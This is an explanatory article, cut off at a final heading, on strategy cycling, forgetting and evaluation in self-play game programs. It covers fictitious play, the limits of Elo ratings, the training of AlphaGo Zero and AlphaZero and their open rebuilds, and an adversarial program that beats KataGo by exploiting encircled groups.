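# Strategy cycling, forgetting and league training in AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and AlphaZero

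## How self-play works, and how it can go round in circles

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies of itself. The program starts weak, plays many games, adjusts to favour the choices that led to wins, and then faces the improved version. Researchers used forms of self-play for checkers and backgammon long before the large systems of the late 2010s made it famous. Those systems were DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess; OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that OpenAI built for the video game Dota 2; and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II.

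A beginner and a grandmaster learn almost nothing from playing each other, because the grandmaster wins whatever the beginner tries. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own standard, and it can surpass human play without a human teacher. But beating yesterday's version of itself is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because in some games a program can do so every day for a year and end up playing as it did at the start.

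### The loop

*Learning to Play* (2026) gives the loop in a few lines of pseudocode for a program that plays by search. The outermost loop runs through tournaments, in each of which the program plays a series of games against itself. At every move, a search routine explores continuations, uses a neural network to evaluate the resulting positions, and chooses a move. The program stores the positions, the moves and the result of each game, replacing old entries with new ones when the store is full. The network then trains on this data to predict both the moves that the search chose and the winner. The newly trained network evaluates positions for both sides in the next tournament.

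Other systems leave out the search and adjust the network directly from wins and losses, but they follow the same basic loop. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) reduces this loop to one repeated step: hold the current agent fixed as the opponent, find an agent that scores better against it, then do the same with the new agent. Game theorists call the strategy that does best against a given opponent, or mixture of opponents, a *best response*. For example, paper is the best response to someone who always plays rock. Each round of self-play is a step towards a best response to the current version of the agent, without using any earlier version.

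Whether that matters depends on the game. A game is *transitive* if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C, and sprinting comes close to this. In the strict form that Balduzzi and colleagues use, every player has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. The player with the highest rating is then the best response to everybody, so in principle a program could train against any fixed opponent. In practice, a program that already beats a weak opponent in 999 games out of 1,000 learns almost nothing from the next thousand. It learns more from playing itself, because those games stay close to even. Self-play works well in a transitive game because a version that beats the last one also beats all the versions before it.

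### Rock, paper, scissors without end

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard *non-transitive* game. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and self-play starts with a program that always plays rock, the best response is paper, which wins one point per game. Paper then becomes the opponent, the best response to it is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. After 300 replacements, each of which won every game against the version before, the program plays rock again. This is *cycling*, in which a training run moves through strategies that each beat the one before, but the program doesn't get stronger overall. Irpan's *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* describes it as one of the intuitive traps of playing only against one's most recent version.

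The usual standard of strength in such a game is the *Nash equilibrium*, because beating the last opponent doesn't show that a player has become stronger. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, it is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is each move a third of the time, at random. *Exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent can win on average against a fixed strategy. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points per game. The even mixture has an exploitability of 0, and always playing the same move has an exploitability of 1. The program above therefore had an exploitability of 1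 at the start and still has it after three hundred improvements.

Real learners change in small steps and can mix their moves, but they may still go round in circles. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of twenty players over 256 generations. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one per move, and the players who scored best against the other population left the most offspring. Every player could have used a nearly even mixture throughout, but the populations cycled, taking about forty generations each time. Stronger selection for winning generally made the cycles shorter.

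### Answering the average of the past

In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a procedure called *fictitious play*. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains it, each player treats all the other's past moves as if they came from one fixed mixed strategy, and plays the best response to it.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact course of the procedure in rock-paper-scissors. Both players open with rock. Paper is the best response to a record of nothing but rock, and it remains the choice for three rounds. The record then holds one rock and three papers, and scissors takes over. Five rounds of scissors pass before rock is worth playing again. The runs keep growing by two: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Wang's formulas give these counts, from which the exploitability follows:

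| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.0022 | 1 |

The average mix of moves approaches a third each of rock, paper and scissors, but the latest move keeps switching between them in long runs. Round 900 ends a run of 59 scissors, and round 90,000 ends a run of 599.

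Julia Robinson's theorem, also from 1951, explains the shrinking column. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the averages converge to the set of Nash equilibria. However, Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that in certain games with a region of equilibria, the average can never settle on any one of them. This does little harm in practice, since a mixture close to any equilibrium is hard to exploit. In games that aren't zero-sum, the averages may not converge even to the set. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium.

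Slow convergence is a more serious problem. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. This is the rate in the table, where a hundred times as many rounds reduce exploitability to a tenth. A counterexample from 2014 depended on breaking ties between equally good moves in the most damaging way. Wang then built a game with ten moves per player in which the error after t rounds shrinks only like t^(−1/3), without relying on such tie-breaking. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which the error shrinks like t^(−1/k). Their game for k = 8 has 76 moves per player, and halving the error there takes roughly 256 times as many rounds. These games are deliberate worst cases, and Karlin's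 rate had long seemed to hold in experiments. But they rule out a general guarantee that responding to past play will get a player near equilibrium in reasonable time.

*Fictitious self-play* (FSP) applies the idea to machine learning. The program trains a best response to a uniform mixture of all its past versions, which it keeps as frozen copies in an *opponent pool*. AlphaStar's variant, prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), picks opponents more often when their results against the learner make them useful for training. Robinson's theorem does not directly apply to either method, because a neural network only approximates a best response. The theorem also covers the average of all versions, whereas a laboratory usually wants to use a single network, often the last one. The right-hand column of the table shows the risk of doing this in a game like rock-paper-scissors.

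Training against a pool of past opponents seems to reduce cycling even without the theorem. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small assembly programs try to crash one another in a shared memory. In each round, the model and a selection procedure evolved a new program, either against the last champion alone or against up to ten earlier champions. Across runs from 96 different starting programs, the longer history led to 77% fewer triplets in which one program beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Some of these cycles remained, and counting them doesn't show why an old program wins.

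### Two reasons for losing to an old version

*Forgetting* is the loss of the ability to beat an opponent that an earlier version could beat, because training no longer includes that opponent. From outside it looks just like cycling, since a new version loses to an old one, but the causes are different. Cycling comes from the game itself, because a player who switches from rock to paper becomes open to scissors however much it remembers. Forgetting results from how the program learns. Suppose a chess program once knew how to refute a reckless opening attack. Its opponents, being copies of itself, stop playing the attack. The network keeps changing to suit other positions, and some weeks later the program has lost the refutation, even though nothing it learned in the meantime required that loss.

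A fair test is whether a single strategy would beat both the old opponent and the new ones. The learner has forgotten if such a strategy exists; otherwise the cycling comes from the game itself.

Concern about forgetting predates deep learning. Ficici and Pollack, in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, described it as the loss of acquired traits that turn out to be needed later, and proposed keeping a collection of useful traits as a mixed strategy. Neural networks are especially prone to forgetting, since training on new data can quickly erase what they learned from older data, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*.

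An experiment with simulated wrestling robots comes close to isolating how much the learner itself contributes to the problem. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) trained each agent only against its most recent version, then tested the final agent against all its saved past versions. Under some settings of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a significant portion of the past versions beat the final agent. Under another setting, the results varied widely from one past version to the next. The paper's own method adds a chain of hidden networks that pull the agent's behaviour back towards what it was at several earlier times. With this method, the final agent beat almost all its past versions and lost narrowly to a few from very late in training.

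The game and the rule for choosing opponents were the same, and only the learner's memory differed, so the game cannot have made most of those defeats unavoidable. The evidence is thin, with three runs of the new method in one wrestling game, but it points clearly to forgetting. Two PPO settings with a heavy penalty on change also forgot little, but they were weaker than the new method at every stage, so a learner can also forget little because it has learned little.

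Training against an opponent can also make a system forget how to perform without one. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports on controllers trained against an adversary that corrupts their sensor readings. In one training scheme, the controller from the ninth round had effectively forgotten how to run the turbines when no adversary was present.

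In large games, cycling and forgetting make each other worse. Once the population has moved on to scissors, the network gets no practice against rock and loses what it had learned about playing against it. Training against a pool of old opponents counteracts both problems, because it keeps old strategies in the training data and makes it less rewarding to counter only the latest version. A pool's success, including in the Core War result, is therefore poor evidence of which problem it fixed.

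### Playing the old versions again

Playing a program against its current self reveals neither fault, because the score stays at 50% whatever the program learns. The remedy is to save old versions and play against them. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a systematic way to do this for pairs of populations evolving against each other. After a run, the best player from each generation plays the best opponent from every earlier generation, and the results fill a grid. If the players improve steadily, they beat older opponents by wider margins. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands in the grid. In the rock-paper-scissors run above, every version beats the one just before it, loses to the one two steps back and draws with the one three steps back, and the pattern repeats for older versions.

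Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 published grids. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had regular bands. They showed that irregular cycling produces the tartan pattern but that random drift through the strategies can too, although some researchers had read the pattern as a sign of cycling. A grid can show that a program now loses to a version it should beat, but finding out why requires looking at the strategies themselves.

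### How a rating can rise while nothing improves

Elo ratings, which come from chess, remain a popular way to measure game-playing agents, as *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes. An *Elo rating* is one number per player, fitted so that differences between ratings predict win rates. The predicted win rate of A against B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)). A lead of 200 points gives a predicted win rate of 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

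Elo cannot represent a cycle because it ranks players in a single order. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, which predicts an even match between paper and rock even though paper always wins. Equal ratings at least don't falsely suggest progress. Elo is more misleading when a game mixes skill and cycling, as most games do. Balduzzi and colleagues proved in a 2019 paper that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

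A three-player example shows how. A, B and C are successive versions of a program. B beats A in 75% of games, C beats B in 75%, and A beats C in 60%. As margins over 50%, these results are 25 points for B over A, 25 for C over B and 10 for A over C. Each player's skill component is its average margin over all three players, counting its margin against itself as 0. This gives (−25 + 10 + 0)/3 = −5 for A, 0 for B and +5 for C. Subtracting the skill differences from the margins leaves a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by 20 points.

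| Match | True win rate | Margin | Due to skill | Due to the cycle | Elo's prediction if all play all | Elo's prediction if only neighbours play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 75% | +25 | +5 | +20 | 55% | 75% |
| C against B | 75% | +25 | +5 | +20 | 55% | 75% |
| C against A | 40% | −10 | +10 | −20 | 60% | 90% |

If all three play each other equally often, their Elo ratings come out at about −35 for A, 0 for B and +35 for C. The ratings rise with each version, which is right in one sense, because C scores better on average than A. But they also imply that C should win 60% of its games against A, when it actually loses 60% of them. The Nash equilibrium of this game gives a different ranking. It uses A and C five times in twelve each and B only twice in twelve, so the lowest-rated player is used as often as the highest-rated.

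Elo ratings are even less reliable when each version plays only its predecessor. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that once a game has a cyclic part, the ratings depend on who plays whom. In a chain of matches, each version's rating is its predecessor's rating plus the gap implied by their results. A 75% win rate is worth 191 points, so if B beats A and C beats B at that rate, A, B and C are rated 0, 191 and 382, which implies that C beats A in 90% of games. Suppose a fourth version plays exactly as A did and beats C in 60% of games, which is worth another 70 points. It is then rated 452, although A is rated 0, and each further cycle adds another 452 points. A single match between the fourth version and A would expose the error, because it would come out even.

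Such cycles occur among real programs. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi and colleagues reanalysed published results for AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program. A variant built on its value network, which estimates who is winning, beat a variant built on its policy network, which proposes moves, in 70% of games. The policy variant beat an independent program called Zen every time, but Zen beat the value variant in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to the full set of eight programs ranked the policy variant above the value variant and the value variant above Zen, so they predicted the wrong winner in both matchups. The result shows that strong Go programs can form a cycle. But two of the three programs were cut-down versions of AlphaGo, so it remains unclear whether a complete program would fall into a cycle while training against itself.

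## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: training without a pool of old opponents

In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned only by playing itself. It had no pool of frozen old versions to practise against, so it should have been prone to both cycling and forgetting, but DeepMind reported neither. Two months later, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero dropped a safeguard that AlphaGo Zero had used, and its ratings still climbed.

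### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a program built around a single neural network. The network takes in a board position with its recent history and returns p, a list of probabilities for the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board, plus passing), and v, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. Training starts from random weights, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

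1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a path through the tree of possible moves. It favours moves that have scored well so far, that the network considers probable, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that value into every move along the path.
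2. The share of simulations that passed through each move gives a new list of probabilities, π. The program draws its first 30 moves at random from π and after that plays the most visited move. The same network guides the search for both sides.
3. When the game ends, the program stores every position together with π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
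4. Training moves p closer to π and v closer to z, and the next games begin. A better network makes for a better search, and a better search gives the network better moves to imitate.

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million.

Step 4 adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce a single quantity, the loss:

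l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gives v = 0.2 and the player to move wins, the term is 0.64; if that player loses, it is 1.44. The second term multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for it, sums the products and reverses the sign. If the search gave one move 80% of its simulations and another 20%, while the network rated them equally, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also gives 80% and 20%. The third term, 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights, discourages the extreme weights that come with memorising the data.

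None of the three terms includes the opponent, which affects training only through the data. Since z is the result of a game between two copies of one network, v is trained to predict who wins when both sides play like the current program, which may differ from who would win under perfect play. The network also predicts the opponent's replies during the search. If it badly underrates a strong reply, the search may hardly examine that reply, and π can then give high probability to a move that loses to it. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the network as chasing a moving target, because the search it imitates improves along with it. The equation does not guarantee that this target moves towards play that no opponent can beat.

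### The 55% gate and its removal

In AlphaGo Zero, only the best network so far generated the training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the current network played 400 games against it. If the current network won more than 55% of them, it became the best network and generated the next games, in batches of 25,000. Silver and colleagues used this test to keep the quality of the data high, and they set the threshold above 50% to avoid promoting a network that had just been lucky.

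AlphaZero dropped this gate. It kept one network, updated it continually and always used the latest weights to play both sides (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

A gate tests each new network against the last champion, so it can catch a network weakened by a bad round of training or a programming error before that network fills the training data with poor games. But the match is only weak evidence of how the network would do against older champions. The AlphaZero preprint says that the best player from all previous iterations generated AlphaGo Zero's training games, yet a new champion had to beat only the champion before it. The description is accurate if Go is transitive among these networks, meaning that a network that beats the champion also beats every network the champion beat. Rock-paper-scissors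 isn't transitive, so paper could replace rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replace scissors, each passing the gate with a perfect score.

The 400 test games can also miss slow forgetting, because a skill that neither network needs in those games can disappear without affecting the score. In an online question session that David Silver and a colleague held after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a program could decay in ways that the test games don't immediately reveal.

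### A short memory of recent games

AlphaGo Zero had some protection against forgetting because it trained on positions sampled uniformly from its most recent 500,000 games. These games made up twenty batches of 25,000, or about a tenth of the three-day run and under 2% of the 40-day run. If games were produced at a steady rate, each would have stayed in this window for about seven hours in the three-day run and seventeen hours in the 40-day run.

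Unlike an opponent pool, the window holds games rather than players. The chess program described earlier could once refute a reckless opening attack. While games with that attack remain in the window, the network keeps training on the recorded refutation. Once 500,000 games have passed without the attack, the last example drops out. Even before then, the recorded games contain only past versions' responses to the attack. A pool would make the current network play against an opponent that still uses it, which would produce new games to train on if the old refutation stopped working.

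Later rebuilds chose different window sizes. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program trained on fewer than 30 GPUs. Its window started at 250,000 positions and grew to about 22 million, out of 241 million generated during the run. *AlphaZero Chess*, a recent rebuild by an individual, keeps 30 rounds of 3,500 games each.

A window of stored games preserves variety only if the games themselves are varied. Early in the training of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon. This made the stored games less varied, which could have reinforced the mistake. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) countered this in *ELF OpenGo* by sampling Black's wins and White's wins equally often.

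The window is probably not the main reason for AlphaGo Zero's stability. Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar method called Expert Iteration, reported in the question session that training still seemed very stable when his team rebuilt the whole data set from scratch in every round. His runs were shorter than DeepMind's, so they can't show what happens over 40 days.

### What DeepMind measured

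After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues write that learning went smoothly and did not suffer from "the oscillations or catastrophic forgetting suggested in prior literature". Their main evidence is a rising curve of Elo ratings, computed from games between successive versions of the program, with additional games against older programs of known strength.

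For AlphaZero, DeepMind plotted such curves over 700,000 training steps. The ratings came from a tournament among versions saved during training, at one second per move, with one outside program in each game to anchor the scale. AlphaZero passed Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after 300,000 steps and the champion shogi program Elmo after 110,000. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final version of the paper from 2018, reports that all independent runs reached similar strength.

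These results rule out pure cycling, because a program that only cycled would not climb past a fixed outside opponent and stay ahead of it. The program could still have cycled partly while improving overall, so that version 40 easily beat version 10 but narrowly lost to version 35. Such a loss would show up in a full table of results between versions but not in an Elo curve. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers present fitted ratings instead of such a table, so the absence of cycling is an inference from Elo.

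The match between the two programs also doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, winning 31 of 50 with White and 29 of 50 with Black. The random error in a 100-game match is about ten percentage points either way. The 2018 paper reports that AlphaZero won 61% of games played with much more thinking time, which makes a real advantage more likely. But AlphaZero had also generated 21 million training games in Go by the preprint's count, over four times as many as its opponent, and trained on larger batches. It ran half as many simulations per move and did not use the board's symmetry, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight versions of each position. The result shows that a program can become extremely strong without a gate, but how much removing the gate helped or hurt is unknown.

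### Changing openings

If a program cycles between strategies, the openings it plays most often should change and later return. AlphaGo Zero's openings did change during its three-day run. At ten hours it preferred a weak corner move. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a corner sequence that human professionals also use, and it later preferred a new variation of its own. The AlphaZero preprint plots how often the program chose each of the twelve most popular human chess openings during training, and these frequencies also change.

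Abandoning the corner move in Go looks like progress, since the move was weak by the standards of later play. Changes in chess openings are harder to interpret, because many players believe that perfect play leads to a draw. If so, several openings may be equally good, and the program has no reason to settle on one. A small accidental preference can then grow, because a move with a higher p attracts more simulations, which raise its share in π, and the network learns an even higher p. The result is drift, a change in preferred openings that makes the program neither stronger nor weaker.

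In a cycle, an abandoned opening would return because it had become effective again. A graph of how often each opening was played can't distinguish this from drift, for the same reason that Cartlidge and Bullock found patchwork grids ambiguous. A direct test would have an early and a late version play many games from the abandoned opening, each taking both colours. If the late version wins more games, dropping the opening was not a loss of skill, but if the early version wins more, the cause is either forgetting or cycling.

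DeepMind ran a related test against Stockfish, reported in the AlphaZero preprint, with 100 games from each of the twelve openings. AlphaZero won more games than it lost from every opening, and lost only 24 of the 1,200. Its worst result was as Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence, with three wins and seven losses. So AlphaZero had not forgotten any of these common openings so badly that Stockfish could win more games than it lost from it. But Stockfish plays very differently from earlier versions of AlphaZero, and might not choose the replies they would have found.

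### What the rebuilds found

ELF OpenGo provides measurements that DeepMind's papers lack. Tian and colleagues trained it without a gate for 1.5 million steps and about 20 million games, then rated the saved versions in two ways. First, they built an Elo curve from matches between neighbouring versions, which rose almost without interruption. Second, they ran a tournament in which about thirty versions, saved every 50,000 steps, all played one another, and used Nash averaging to score each version against the Nash equilibrium mixture of the whole group. The Nash averaging scores fell between steps 300,000 and 400,000, where the Elo curve showed no decline.

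The gap between the two curves shows that a large Go program can do worse against its own earlier versions while its Elo rating keeps rising. Tian and colleagues also found that comparing successive versions every 25,000 steps instead of every 50,000 raised the ratings further. The drop could be cycling, forgetting or ordinary instability. It occurred while the learning rate was at its highest, which points towards instability, but strength still varied widely between versions after the rate was lowered. The version the team chose came from step 1.29 million, so the last network of the run was not the best one. Even if a laboratory always trains with the latest network, it still has to test older ones before deciding which to use.

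*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes Leela Zero as one of the most faithful rebuilds of AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero kept a gate, a match that each new network had to pass before it was accepted, until the volunteer effort ended in February 2021. Its chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero, loosened its gate early. *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now* (Linscott, March 2018) announced that the project would drop its 55% requirement and accept any new network unless the match showed it to be more than 50 Elo points weaker.

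Another contributor explained that a network should play the moves it has just learned to favour as soon as possible. If the network overrates a move, the side that plays it will lose, and training on those games can correct the mistake. A strict gate keeps those games out of training. The table shows how strict each rule is, calculated from the number of games, ignoring draws and assuming 600 games for Leela Chess Zero.

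| Program | Condition for taking over | Chance if 20 points stronger | Chance if equally strong | Chance if 50 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | more than 55% of 400 games | 18% | 2% | almost none |
| KataGo | at least 100 wins in 200 games | 81% | 53% | 2% |
| Leela Chess Zero, from March 2018 | no more than 50 points weaker | over 99% | over 99% | 50% |
| AlphaZero | none | certain | certain | certain |

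AlphaGo Zero's gate rejected about four in five networks that were 20 Elo points stronger than the champion. Training continued from the newest weights whether or not they had passed, so the improvement wasn't lost, but the stronger network had to wait before it could generate games. KataGo's rule seems better if the aim is to catch serious regressions. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation, so a mild gate clearly doesn't prevent fast learning. However, Wu changed so many other parts of the method that the speed can't be credited to the gate.

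Within days, Leela Chess Zero volunteers were arguing over whether the looser rule had made their program worse. One pointed to three long dips in the rating graph and blamed the weaker selection. Network 92 was 130 points below network 83 on that graph, but finished 20 points ahead when the two played each other. Another volunteer then matched network 94 against network 83 from a set of prepared openings, and after 64 games the newer network was about 40 points behind. Neither match settles the question, because chance alone easily produces a 20-point gap in 600 games without draws, and 64 games can't reliably distinguish a 40-point deficit from equality. The project was also adjusting its learning schedule at the time, because some networks had fitted their training data too closely.

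Michel Van den Bergh, a participant in the same thread, identified two faults in the graph. Each match used only the few openings that the networks preferred at the time. As those preferences changed, the graph added together gains measured in different openings. The sum need not predict how the first and last networks would fare against each other. Changing openings can therefore distort a chain of ratings even when the networks never return to an earlier strategy.

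The second fault comes from using the same matches both to select networks and to measure progress. If a project keeps only the winners among equally strong networks, its record will show steady improvement that didn't happen. The effect can be large even when the test is strict. Suppose 700 equally strong networks attempt AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test. About 14 will pass by luck, each with an apparent lead of at least 35 Elo points, and a graph that adds up those leads will rise by about 500 points. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win shows that its progress was real, but part of any curve built this way may come from selection.

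### Search in place of old opponents

The rebuilds leave the stability of these programs unexplained, because neither a gate nor a window accounts for it. Gwern Branwen raised this with DeepMind, arguing that deep reinforcement learning and self-play are both notorious for forgetting, so combining them from a random start should have been a disaster. Silver credited the search. Many other methods adjust a network towards whatever has just won, and later adjustments can undo earlier improvements. AlphaGo Zero first uses search to find much better play than the network's own, then trains the network to reproduce it.

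Anthony offered a more detailed account. A network without search may learn to win by steering towards a position that its current opponent handles badly, and only later learn that the position was never good. With search, the side under attack can look ahead and find the right defence during the game, before the network has been trained to aim for that position. Search also helps in positions that no longer appear in the training games. The network may have forgotten how to refute the reckless opening attack, but a search of 1,600 simulations may find the refutation again.

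If this is right, search partly replaces an opponent pool by supplying strong replies that the latest network would not find on its own. Search can then also hide forgetting. AlphaGo Zero's final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its most probable move. The training curves all rate the program with search, so a network could forget a good deal with little effect on the curves, provided the search kept recovering what was lost.

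The explanation fits the evidence, but DeepMind did not publish an experiment that tests it by running the same training with and without search and comparing how much each version forgets. Search also has limits. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo was slow to learn ladders, long forcing sequences that can cross the whole board, and never fully mastered them. Researchers later trained otherwise weak opponents that could beat KataGo, so search does not find every refutation. Go and chess may simply need less variety among training opponents than other games do.

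The missing measurements are now much cheaper to make. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo using current AI coding tools, told Dwarkesh Patel that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. A tournament among all the saved versions of such a program, played once with search and once without, would show whether the program cycles and how much its network forgets.

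## KataGo: losses to a weak opponent trained to beat it

KataGo's networks are public, so anyone can play against them as often as they like to look for weaknesses that AlphaZero-style training has missed. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although a beginner could beat that opponent.

Wu built KataGo on AlphaZero's training loop, with some additions. The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move and who will own each point at the end, so it learns more from every game. Hand-written code marks for the network which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, the forcing sequence that ELF OpenGo never fully mastered. Volunteers have continued KataGo's training on their computers since an earlier run ended in June 2020. By mid-2022, its strongest network played like a weak professional without search, and with a few hundred simulations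 per move it played better than any human.

### Training only to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze that network and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary's training followed AlphaZero's loop with two changes. First, it played every game against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run the network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

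The adversary's network had about 1 million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million. It started from random weights and would have lost every game to the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that used more search.

The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the scoring rules still favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% of KataGo's training computation. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, a second adversary emerged with a different method, which also worked against KataGo without the patch:

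| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout. At 10 million simulations, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

Training the second adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10%. By either estimate, the adversary did not win by training for longer and becoming a better Go player.

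### The encircled ring

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a group that forms a closed ring, and then capturing it.

Wang and colleagues describe one game move by move, with KataGo playing Black and using 1,600 simulations. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group that any experienced player would have considered dead. KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. From move 74 onwards, the adversary slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. After that, it lost the ring and the game. In such games, KataGo typically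 rates its chances above 99% almost to the end, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

Wu suspects that the network counts the liberties of a ring more than once. Information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network, and it can travel around a ring without the network detecting that it has already counted them. The network would then evaluate the group as much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself causes the error. When they broke the ring by changing one or two stones, without affecting the best move or the safety of any group, many KataGo networks evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

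More search corrects some of these errors. The researchers tested KataGo on ten positions, each its last chance to win in a game it lost. With the original 1,600 simulations it chose a losing move every time, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But an adversary trained against more search set its traps further ahead, and the average gap between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million simulations per move, even a billion simulations didn't produce a winning move.

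This limits Silver's and Anthony's explanation that search kept AlphaGo Zero stable. The network guides the search, so if the network rates the ring as safe, few simulations explore the moves that would capture it.

### A cycle between a champion, a novice and everyone in between

The adversary is a poor Go player. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it as both Black and White. The researchers also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games against the public and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search still modelled its opponents as KataGo, which may have lost it some games, though Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much.

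KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle includes a program far stronger than any human, although many researchers expect Go to become more transitive as players get stronger. The cycle also produces absurd Elo ratings. Based only on its 97% win rate against KataGo, the novice-level adversary would be rated about 620 points above the best open-source Go program.

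People can also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the same way without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He won again after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap that would normally be hopeless even against a human professional. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 simulations per move. Without further training, the adversary itself won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo's code or to one set of weights.

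### Why self-play didn't find it

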